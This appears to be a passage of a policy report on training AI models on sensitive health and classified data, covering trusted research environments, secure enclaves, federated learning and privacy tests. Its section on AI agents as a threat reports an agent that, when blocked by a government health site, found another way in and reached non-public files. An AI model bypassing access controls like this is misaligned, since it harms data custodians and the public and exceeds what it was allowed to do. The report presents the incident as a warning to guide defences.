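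Two programs on the same channel could communicate, but the connection failed when the researchers changed one program's channel number. They then gave a third program the credentials of one of the first two and had it try to listen in. It could not connect because the system also checks an identity that a program can't change from inside its container.

The container system added a small delay. Short messages between machines took about 3.1 microseconds with it and 2.2 without it, and the separate channels added no measurable delay beyond that. Large transfers still reached the network's full speed of 200 gigabits a second. Watson and colleagues also ran a language model with 405 billion weights across two machines on the same system. They used it only to answer prompts and did not train it, but the result suggests that isolation won't slow large models much.

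Security and storage need more work. Programs that used the fast network had to run with broad privileges, which gives attackers more ways in and, as Watson and colleagues concede, weakens the isolation. The encrypted storage was on the machines' own disks, so a project with a very large dataset might have to reserve more machines than it needed for computing. The attack test was preliminary, and nobody in the study trained a large model on patient records.

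A follow-up project is closer to real use. DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE* describes a 12-month, £487,300 project to connect TREs at the Turing Institute and King's College London to both supercomputers. It is one of eight projects that DARE UK is funding from April 2026. The project will test this setup on heart scans, breast cancer tissue and brain images, using data from UK Biobank and King's. One of the collections O'Reilly lists has 170,000 brain scans from 40,000 patients.

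Even if these trials succeed, O'Reilly thinks the system will need much more work before it can serve hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers. The teams still have to work out how to keep one shared copy of each dataset up to date and how to serve researchers who have no home TRE. The host is also a weak point, because its administrators could look inside the isolated section even though its agreement forbids this. O'Reilly thinks relying on the agreement may not be enough for highly sensitive data, and proposes adding a form of secure enclave that uses processors to hide data from the host.

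### Approval times, cost and use

Much of the evidence on approval times is anecdotal. Ivarsson told the committee that some researchers had taken full maternity leave for one or two children and returned to find their data still unavailable. HDRS wants to cut the wait from months or years to weeks, and she expects to report on it, which should eventually provide a proper measure of approval times.

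OpenSAFELY's first round for research beyond COVID-19 gives a rough idea of how long approval takes. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* lists an application period of 23 February to 30 April 2026, with decisions due by 31 May. NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) show that an advisory group was still reviewing applications on that date, including one it supported for a University of Nottingham study of tests for bowel cancer. If that application came from the spring round, it was still under review ten weeks after decisions were due.

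OpenSAFELY told applicants that the same round introduced a £25,000 charge for project teams. That would matter little to a drug company but might be significant for a small start-up, especially before it knows whether the records will improve its model. Applicants also had to show that they had funding or would have it before they started.

*The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice for patients from Clifton Rise Family Practice, reports that OpenSAFELY has supported 200 approved COVID-19 projects and over 90 papers. UK Biobank supplied copies of its data to far more projects, but it had been open much longer and was not limited to one disease, so the difference in project numbers doesn't show how much a TRE discourages research.

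These figures also mostly cover statistical studies. Smaller machine-learning projects take place in TREs too. For example, OneLondon's *Data Use Register* lists a study that will refine a model for predicting blood pressure response using GP records from north central London. The NHS England environment has also hosted Foresight, a generative model of patient histories that led to a dispute over permission. But a few projects provide little evidence about whether TREs could serve many developers at once.

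### The argument over delay

Researchers complain most about having to ask several bodies for the same thing. Each of the 11 regional NHS environments in England has its own access process, so a national study may need many approvals and contracts. Baroness Willis, a member of the Lords committee who has tried to get access to some of these databases, feared that people would "carry on talking and talking" and be no further along in three years. Ivarsson said many small companies don't apply in Britain and often buy data from other countries instead. If so, figures on approval times understate the problem, because they leave out companies that never applied.

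Custodians argue that access depends on public trust, which local control helps to maintain. Baroness Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, told the committee that the public was uncomfortable with one body controlling all the data in a single place. Ivarsson added that people understand their regional services and take comfort from them. Blackwood also said that public confidence has to be maintained after it is won. About 3% to 5% of the population has opted out of having their records used for research. If many more did so after a scandal, models would learn from a smaller and less representative group.

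*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, argues that some people treat AI as an excuse to do what they like with NHS records, and that the rules are what make the research trustworthy.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different checks. Ten committees reading the same application protect patients little better than one good committee, and Ivarsson herself wants to remove the duplication. Output checking does add protection, as UK Biobank found after running a platform without it. A custodian that wants to save time should merge approvals and keep output checking. It could also publish how long each stage takes, so researchers can see which one is delaying them.

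### What the National Data Library offers

The National Data Library, which has over £100 million of public funding, was supposed to make government data easier to use. Johnson and Refsum hoped it would link restricted records across departments. The government launched something much more modest in 2026. The Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library* describes the library as the new name for data.gov.uk, the existing portal for open data.

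By August 2026 its staff had published over 70 pages of selected datasets and removed more than 60,000 broken links. The National Data Library (2026) roadmap, dated October, prioritises better search and a more reliable platform. Helping people find data "beyond open data" is only a long-term aim, and the roadmap rules out hosting data or providing data exchange tools for now.

For a developer, the library is a better catalogue of data that anyone could already download. This is useful because AI agents performed badly with the old portal, but the library provides neither a TRE nor computing power. A developer who wants linked tax or school records still has to apply to whoever holds them.

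### What the Health Data Research Service offers

HDRS is closer to what a model developer needs. It is a government-owned company with £600 million in funding over five years, £500 million from the government and £100 million from the Wellcome charity. It is meant to give researchers a "single front door" to health records from all four UK nations. The first linked collection would combine GP, hospital, prescription and death records. OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) also lists genomic data and diagnostic images as part of the plan.

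Ivarsson told the committee that HDRS would allow AI training, but only inside "air-locked" TREs. The data could not leave, the service would audit all activity, and staff would review any output before releasing it. She compared this to a reading library, where people use the books on the premises, rather than a lending library. She did not rule out lending in the future if the technology made it safe. Her answer does not make clear whether a developer could ever take a model's weights out of the TRE.

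In June, HDRS was also still discussing with the government what computing power it might be able to use, and Ivarsson could not yet say how much it would need. FRIDGE would be one way to provide it. HDRS plans to cover its own costs by about 2030, so developers will probably have to pay, but it had not yet set its prices.

The Health Data Research Service is still at an early stage. It launched in July 2026, according to BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026). A month earlier, Ivarsson said it had only nine people. About half of its first-year funding was for maintaining existing services, including OpenSAFELY and the regional environments. An undated NHS England page, *Health Data Research Service*, promised the first services by the end of 2026.

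On 6 December HDRS announced £7.2 million for 11 projects that will test ways of connecting records. In one, University College London will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider health records, the kind of dataset the start-up in the example would want. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) says that researchers will analyse the data in secure environments. It also mentions 43 further projects to improve the technology, and describes the service as still "being built".

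## Secure enclaves, classified facilities and training across sites

A trusted research environment (TRE) limits what researchers can do with data, but the people who run its machines can usually see the data. A custodian may not want to trust these operators, especially if it rents the machines from a company or borrows part of a supercomputer. A secure enclave is meant to block their access too, either by isolating the data inside a processor or by doing all the computing in a guarded building.

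### How a hardware enclave works

Computers routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit over a network. But a program has to decrypt the data to work on them, and an administrator can then read them from the machine's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

A health ministry could train a model inside a secure enclave on a rented machine. The processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the processor. An administrator who copies the memory, or a thief who removes the memory chips, gets only encrypted data.

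Encryption alone wouldn't stop the administrator from replacing the ministry's program with one that copies the records. Remote attestation lets the ministry check for this from a distance. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program and its settings, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The ministry checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor with up-to-date software, and that

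*H*(program running) = *H*(program approved)

where *H* is the hash.

The last step is key release. The records arrive at the machine encrypted, and the ministry keeps the data key needed to decrypt them. The enclave generates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them, and includes the public key in the signed report. If the report passes both checks, the ministry encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave, which alone holds the private key needed to decrypt it.

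| Step | Whom it keeps out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory | The host's administrators, other customers on the machine, thieves | The program inside the enclave can read everything |
| Remote attestation | A host that runs a different program or a fake enclave | The approved program may have a flaw nobody noticed |
| Key release | Anyone who has only the encrypted files, and developers who change the code after approval | An enclave that already has the key can keep using it until it shuts down |

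Attestation proves which program an enclave is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved code writes patients' details into an error log, the enclave will still run it. Someone still has to read the code and check its output.

A hardware enclave can also protect a developer's secret model. The developer can release the key to its weights only after the same checks, so neither side has to show the other its weights or data. Both must trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in another country.

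### How much slower training becomes

The slowdown depends mainly on how often data have to leave a protected chip. A GPU has its own memory in the same package, so its arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting what goes in and out. Answering prompts on one GPU moves little data in or out. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues at the company Phala Network measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language model queries.

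Training on several GPUs creates much more traffic. After each step, the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around in a ring. The sender has to encrypt each piece, and the receiver has to check and decrypt it. In 2025 Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California found that a training step took on average 8 times as long on four protected GPUs as on four unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case.

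If training took 8 times as long as usual, a 20-day run would last more than five months. A large run might slow down even more, because Lee and colleagues found that the overhead of protected communication grows with the number of GPUs. Newer hardware should help, and Nvidia says its Blackwell chips encrypt traffic between GPUs with almost no loss of speed. A custodian can measure the slowdown by running a few hundred training steps with and without protection on the machines it plans to use. Fine-tuning a small model on one GPU avoids most of the slowdown.

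### Known weaknesses

Researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware enclaves. Some used side channels, inferring secrets from clues such as timing or power use without reading the protected memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, which is one reason the custodian should check the software version during attestation.

Other attacks require physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys. Stealing an attestation key is especially serious because it can let a fake enclave pass the custodian's checks. Chip manufacturers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks.

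A hardware enclave protects well against a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but poorly against a hostile organisation that controls the building. It would suit a project like FRIDGE, whose host is a known organisation bound by an agreement. For classified data, a state will want to guard the building as well.

### The Pentagon's plan for classified training

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Training would take place in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would be the sole owner of the data, and company staff would be cleared to see it only in rare cases. OpenAI and xAI were the likely participants, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*.

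Keeping the company's engineers away from the data makes leaks less likely but training harder. Engineers who can't look at the records may struggle to work out why a run failed, as happens with OpenSAFELY. The Pentagon would need people with security clearances who understand both the data and how the model is trained.

The possible benefit is a model that gives more accurate and detailed answers about situations resembling past events that never became public. The Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder. This is a sensible way to find faults before any secrets are at risk, but it can't show how much the classified data would improve the model, because a model may learn different things from a satellite image than from an informant's report.

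Most of the Pentagon's announcements since March have been about using models rather than training them:

- On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all of them were already authorised to do so.
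- In June President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It also told agencies to protect the most advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).
- At the end of August it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported.
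- By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, a senior official told reporters. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, traces the move to a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

This evidence doesn't establish whether training on classified data has begun. A fine-tuned model called Defense Llama was already running on classified networks in 2024, but *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) reports that its developer, Scale AI, trained it on military doctrine, humanitarian law and guides for intelligence work. Such guides can teach a model how analysts write, which is less risky than training it on what their sources said.

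The break with Anthropic also shows a drawback of training models on classified data. If the Pentagon had fine-tuned an Anthropic model on its secrets, it would have had to repeat the training on another company's model. Documents that a model only reads, without being trained on them, can stay in place when the model changes.

### Why one model can blur need-to-know limits

Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments. To enter one, an analyst must have a high clearance and also need the information for their work. This limits the damage any one person can do.

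In a document system, each file has a label, and the software checks the reader's permissions before opening it. Training mixes what the model learns from many files into the same weights, and there is no way to label each weight with the compartment it came from. If the model trains on *k* compartments, the only people who can safely use it without further controls are those cleared for all of them:

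*U* = *U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ ∩ … ∩ *U*ₖ

where *U*₁ is the group cleared for the first compartment, and so on. This group can be very small. Suppose an agency has 10,000 analysts and five compartments, each open to 30% of them. If the permissions are unrelated, only about 24 analysts can enter all five. In practice permissions overlap more than this, but most of the agency would still be unable to use the model.

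If the agency opens the model to everyone, an analyst could ask about a subject outside their work and get an answer based on reports they are not allowed to read. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst asking for the real names of agents in Asia. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most* (German, 2026) quotes him as saying that compartmentalisation then "goes out the window".

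The agency could train the model to refuse such questions, but users sometimes find ways around refusals. Refusals also work poorly when a secret affects an answer without appearing in it. For example, a model trained on plans for an operation might advise against sending a convoy down a particular road, and the analyst would learn something from that advice alone.

A common alternative is retrieval, in which the agency keeps a separate library of documents for each group of users and the model reads only from the library that the person asking may use. The Iraq analyst who asked about Asia would find nothing, because the answer is in neither the analyst's library nor the model. Many such systems also delete the question and answer at the end of the session.

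Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for these systems, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But his reasoning holds regardless, and Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, describes the same dilemma. If an agency gives a model too much information, "it knows too much", and if it gives too little, the model can't do its job.

A model that uses retrieval to read a few reports at a time may miss a pattern spread across thousands, and finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to train on the reports. As a compromise, an agency could train a small set of extra weights for each compartment and load them only for cleared users. The model would then learn patterns within a compartment but not connections between compartments.

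### Rules written for databases

US intelligence agencies also face legal limits when they fine-tune models themselves. Under interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, an agency that trains a model on data covered by its privacy guidelines, such as information about Americans, must follow those guidelines when it uses, searches, keeps or shares the data.

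Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for model weights. An official can find and delete a record in a database, but can't do the same with what a model learned from it. A cautious agency may therefore give up on training and buy commercial models that are harder to inspect. Feldman proposes exempting models built with verifiable privacy protections and changing the guidelines to distinguish storing information from learning from it.

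The practical problem is real, but the distinction between learning and storage is less clear than Feldman suggests, because models sometimes memorise particular records. A verified limit on memorisation would be a better test than a general rule. The guidance also leaves room for training on much of the Pentagon's material, since a battlefield assessment or a satellite image of a foreign base may contain no information about Americans. The guidance was due for review every six months, but the government had published no revision by the time Feldman wrote.

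### The Genesis Mission and other US secure computing

The Genesis Mission is meant to serve scientists as well as security agencies, so its platform has to handle data of very different sensitivity. The executive order that launched it calls for secure access to "appropriate" datasets, including open, proprietary and federally curated ones, subject to the rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property. It also requires the Department of Energy (DOE) to vet outside users and apply strict, uniform rules to their access. The order provides a way to get access to data, but it doesn't entitle any company to use a particular dataset.

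*AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) describes DOE's plan for a federated design rather than a single database. The laboratories and other bodies that hold the data remain responsible for curating them and controlling access. Each one registers with the platform and accepts a "data contract", which sets the requirements for taking part. Users would reach the data through a common gateway.

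Every dataset would need at least a catalogue entry so that people and software can find it. A data card would explain its contents and how to get access, and the most valuable published datasets would also have a longer data sheet on their limits and intended uses. These documents would help developers choose datasets before applying for them, and might avoid the problems that AI agents had with vague titles on Britain's data portal.

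The platform would also have green, yellow and red "security fabrics", or zones. Keeping them separate is harder when a project combines data from more than one, such as open climate data and restricted weapons research, because the result may be more sensitive than either source. Grisham, who helps lead the mission's data team, lists this aggregation problem among the major challenges, along with data use agreements and different access rules for people and AI agents.

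A planned feature of the platform may store the reasoning and answers its AI agents produce and use them to improve later models. This could make the problem worse, because an answer from the red zone could carry secrets into a model that people use in the green zone. DOE could prevent this by giving each stored answer the same restrictions as the most sensitive data the agent read.

The executive order set a goal of demonstrating a first working version of the platform within 270 days, or by 21 August 2026. The platform's status in late 2026 is unclear. DOE's *American Science Cloud*, an undated page about one of the platform's main parts, mentions early prototypes that scientists are using but describes what the cloud will do "once deployed".

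The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended building secure computing environments at DOE and the National Science Foundation, where approved users could apply AI to restricted federal data. It proposed an online portal for the foundation's National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project, to help people find such uses. The plan did not settle whether a developer could remove a model trained in one of these environments.

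### Federated learning

Genesis is federated in that several bodies keep control of their own data. Federated learning is a more specific technique for training one model on records that stay in different places. It could, for example, help train a model on all of England's GP records, which two companies hold for most practices.

A coordinating server sends a copy of the model to each site. Each site trains its copy on local records for a while, then sends back the new weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to sites with more records:

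*w* = (*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*)*w*ₖ

Here *w*₁ stands for the weights from the first site, *n*₁ for its number of records, *n* for the total number of records and *k* for the number of sites. Suppose one hospital has 80,000 records and another has 20,000. If one weight is 0.50 at the first and 0.70 at the second, the average is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54. The server sends the averaged model back to both hospitals and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times.

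Soltan and colleagues (2024) tested this in English hospitals with a model that used routine blood tests and vital signs to detect COVID-19. Each hospital group trained its copy on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card. Three groups contributed records of about 131,000 patients. A neural network trained only on local records scored 0.57 in Oxford and 0.62 in Portsmouth, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The shared model scored 0.87 in Oxford and 0.88 in Portsmouth.

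The gain was large partly because the local models had few cases to learn from, with fewer than 1,800 COVID-19 patients in the training data. A simpler statistical model also improved, but by about half as much. The experiment shows that sharing a model can help hospitals that each have few examples of a disease, but not that federated learning works as well for models with billions of weights.

Sending large models back and forth between sites uses a lot of bandwidth. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending it to ten sites and back 100 times would move about 28 terabytes. That is much less data than petabytes of scans, but every site would also need enough GPUs to train the model, and the slowest site could delay the others.

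Averaging also works less well when sites record things differently. If two hospitals record blood sugar in different units, their copies of the model will learn contradictory rules. The hospitals have to agree on units and codes before training starts, and no central team can check all the records for mistakes.

#### What a site's updates can reveal

The records stay at their sites, but the updated weights can still reveal something about the records. The hospitals can reduce this risk with secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of their updates without receiving any single update in readable form. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so each update looks random but the sum is correct.

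Secure aggregation hides each site's contribution from the server, but if only two sites take part, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to find the other's. Protection improves with more sites, as long as most of them don't collude. Another option is to run the averaging in a hardware enclave, which would also let the sites check that the server is using the approved program.

Federated learning removes the need to move records between sites, but the finished model can be as risky to release as one trained on the same data in a single place.

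### AI agents as a threat

Security plans for sensitive data usually focus on people, such as hackers, dishonest employees and researchers who share a password. AI agents, which can take many actions on their own to complete a task, add a threat that exists even when nobody intends harm.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered part of an Australian government health website without permission. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research public health spending. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found another way in and reached non-public files linked to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

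Reports differ on how serious the breach was. Some news coverage described the files as health care records. OpenAI said that it found no evidence the agent had accessed patient records, and that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to be involved, but the investigation was still under way. A week later, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* that the agent had also reached crime data.

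The delay in reporting is better established. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion occurred. Hall writes in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that OpenAI did this through a generic public email address. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a warning about AI agents after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent had already entered the health website by then, but OpenAI did not yet know.

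The incident shows that an agent with a harmless task may try to get around a security barrier. The portal was a public website, though, so the incident isn't evidence that an agent could break into a secure enclave. A custodian that publishes statistics on one system and keeps sensitive records on another should make sure there is no path between them.

AI agents may also work inside an enclave, because developers increasingly use them to write and debug training code. Remote attestation gives less assurance for an agent than for an ordinary program. It can confirm that the approved agent is running, but the agent decides what to do only after it starts, and it may write code that nobody has reviewed.

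A custodian could let agents work on synthetic records outside the enclave, then have a person approve the final code before it runs on real records. If an agent has to work with the real data, the custodian should limit it to the tables it needs and block its internet access. The custodian should also keep the activity log on a separate system that the agent can't change, and require the developer to report any unauthorised access within hours.

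## Checking a trained model before it leaves

Trusted research environments (TREs), secure enclaves and federated learning keep the records in place, but training in any of them produces a file of weights that the developer usually wants to take away. Output checkers can't review that file as they would a table. Reading a model with 160 million weights, small by current standards, would take five years at one number per second, and the reader would learn nothing from it. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) states that a checker's failure to see anything disclosive in a model "does not remotely suggest that it is safe".

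A dishonest user could also smuggle records out inside the weights. Changing the last binary digit of each weight barely affects a model's predictions, and 160 million such digits can store 20 megabytes, enough for 40 characters about each of half a million people. Staff can block this trick by scrambling those digits before release. It is harder to find out what a model absorbed during honest training.

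### What a model retains about one person

Researchers measure memorisation by training many models, each on a random half of a dataset. For a given record, they compare the predictions of the models that trained on it with those of the models that didn't. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 models this way on each of four medical datasets, so about 100 of the 200 had trained on any given patient's data.

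The results depended heavily on the type of model. In emergency department records, Knolle and colleagues detected memorisation in 93.53% of training records with a random forest, 3.61% with a neural network and 0.77% with logistic regression. A random forest combines many decision trees, and each tree can keep splitting patients into smaller groups until a group contains one person. Logistic regression has roughly one weight per variable, which leaves little room to store details about individuals. A detectable shift in a prediction can still be tiny, so the 93.53% figure doesn't mean that an outsider could recover that share of the records.

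An attacker can exploit such shifts through membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership can itself be the secret, for example if the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic. The attacker runs the person's record through the model, notes how confident the model is, and calculates

*Λ* = Pr(this confidence if the record was in the training data) / Pr(this confidence if it was not)

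The attacker estimates the two probabilities by training similar models with and without the record. Multiplying the attacker's earlier odds by *Λ* gives the new odds. If *Λ* is 5, a suspicion of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) rises to about 4.8% (odds of 5 to 99).

Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. In simulations, Knolle and colleagues found that models more often missed a new condition in patients whose earlier records they had trained on, because the old records pulled the prediction towards the patient's previous state of health. For heart traces, the researchers could still detect an effect on some predictions more than 25 years later. Such effects were uncommon in the emergency department data, where a random forest's predictions changed detectably for 2.25% of later records. But a national health model will usually serve the same population its training data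 came from, and removing names from the data makes it hard for a hospital to know which patients contributed.

### Tests on models of patient histories

A model that predicts diagnoses may be right because of medical knowledge rather than memory. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, using a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of US hospital records. When they gave the model only a patient's demographic details, it predicted sensitive diagnoses about as well as chance. When they gave it the first 50 codes of the patient's record, it scored between 0.72 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

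Some of that improvement came from ordinary medical inference. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In a more worrying case, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of simulated futures for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, although Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no relevant clue in the record. Even this doesn't prove memorisation, because heavy drinkers fall more often than other people.

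Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested for memorisation using labels that medical knowledge could not predict. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients' records and trained a model with 49.5 million weights. Then they gave the model each patient's history and measured which label it rated more likely. The model scored 0.500, the same as guessing, for patients outside the training data and 0.549 for patients in it. It had therefore retained some information about individuals, but too little to identify most people's labels reliably.

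They also ran two tests on a matching model without the labels:

- Given up to 400 items of a patient's history, the model had to reproduce the next 100. It did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others.
- Given just enough of a history to single out one patient with depression, it produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for others.

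The depression test may have missed some memorisation, because the diagnosis often came too late in the record for the model to reach it. The label test can detect strong memorisation, though. When Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

These results are fairly reassuring for a small model trained carefully on many patients. They are weaker evidence about models with billions of weights, or models fine-tuned on a few hundred people with a rare disease. An average can hide a few badly exposed patients, so a custodian should also look at the worst cases.

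### Differential privacy

Passing these tests shows only that the attacks they include failed. Differential privacy limits what any attack could achieve, including one that nobody has invented yet. The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one patient's record. Because training involves chance, each dataset could lead to many different models. In the form that *iGRAIL* (2026), a design for training across hospitals, applies to patient records, a training method *M* is differentially private if

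Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + *δ*

for every set *O* of possible results. Here exp(*ε*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *ε*. It limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller *ε* gives more protection. *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

If *δ* is zero, the definition means that the *Λ* in a membership inference attack can never exceed exp(*ε*). Suppose a snooper thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's record is in the training data. With *ε* = 1, the model can multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by at most 2.72, so the snooper's belief can't rise above

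2.72 / (2.72 + 99) = 2.7%

With *ε* = 8, the limit on *Λ* is 2,981, and the belief could reach

2,981 / (2,981 + 99) = 96.8%

These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them. But at *ε* = 8 the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty, so the custodian has to rely on tests again.

Many real systems use values this high. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) cites about 8 for Apple's iOS keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 US census, and uses about 13.4 for its own model. At 13.4, the snooper's belief could rise from 1% to over 99.9%. The paper defends this choice by arguing that the main threat is a server reconstructing patients' records, not an attacker with unlimited computing power. That is reasonable while the model stays among cooperating hospitals, but less so once strangers can download the weights.

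A custodian should also ask what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, has a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). If a hospital trained a model this way and one patient's history filled four sequences, the guarantee for that patient would weaken to roughly *ε* = 8. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance that can help custodians evaluate such claims.

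Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from using general patterns to draw conclusions about a person. If a model learns that smokers often get lung cancer, an insurer can apply that to a smoker whose record was never in the data.

### Clipped gradients and added noise

Private training changes how the program calculates the gradient, *g*, at each step:

1. It picks a random batch of *B* records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
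2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit *c* down to length *c*, which is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by *B*.

In symbols,

*g* = (clip(*g*₁) + clip(*g*₂) + … + clip(*g*_B) + noise) / *B*

Clipping limits how far one patient can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. Privacy accounting then calculates the total *ε* from the share of records in each batch, the amount of noise, the number of steps and *δ*.

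The program adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch reduces the noise's effect. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, more than twice the number of patients in Stibbe and colleagues' training data. A custodian with a small dataset can't use batches of that size, so it has to accept a less accurate model or weaker protection.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. It scored 11.24 on a trivia test, against 39.75 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and 51.78 on easy school science questions, against 71.34. Its developers say it performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe than Gemma 3.

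The developers tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorisation, while all the ordinary Gemma models they compared reproduced some of their training text.

Fine-tuning an ordinary model privately reduces accuracy less, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. The protection can also cancel out the benefit of those data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI topics too recent for it to know about. They asked it to write articles on these topics and used software to check each claim against the original.

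| Model | Correct claims on AI topics |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with *ε* = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with *ε* = 8 | 31.6% |

The new data improved the model by 4.8 points without privacy, by 0.9 with *ε* = 16, and not at all with *ε* = 8. The losses were smaller for science topics, which GPT-J had already learned something about. The privately trained models often made false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. A health service that wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes would have to take that risk seriously.

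Private training also takes longer, because the program handles each record's gradient separately. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), private training raised the training time of one clinical model from 486 to 2,012 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a small model, but the same slowdown would turn a 20-day run into almost three months.

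Accuracy can fall further at strict privacy settings. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* reports that values of *ε* below 1 typically make complex risk predictions no better than guessing. A custodian that plans to require private training should therefore use it in the trial that measures how much the dataset improves the model. Otherwise, it may approve a project for a benefit that disappears under private training.

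### Automated tests and a wider risk assessment

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that helps TRE staff decide whether a model can leave. It runs some checks before training, when the plan is still easy to change. The TRE records the settings it will accept in a file that researchers can't edit, and the software warns researchers whose choices are too risky. For example, the standard settings for a random forest allow groups of one patient, so the TRE can set a higher minimum group size.

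SACRO-ML tests the trained model by attacking it. One test uses the membership inference method described above. Another gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage by revealing how the model responds to records that were in the training data and to records that weren't. Smith and colleagues include this worst case because the TRE can't control which attacks people will invent after the model leaves.

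A third test hides one fact about each person, such as their smoking status, and tries to fill it in using the model. A useful model will sometimes help with this even for strangers, so the software calculates

risk ratio = share of training records exposed / share of unseen records exposed

If the attack succeeds for 6% of training records and 4% of unseen ones, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests the model is leaking information about its training data. The results go into a report for the output checkers.

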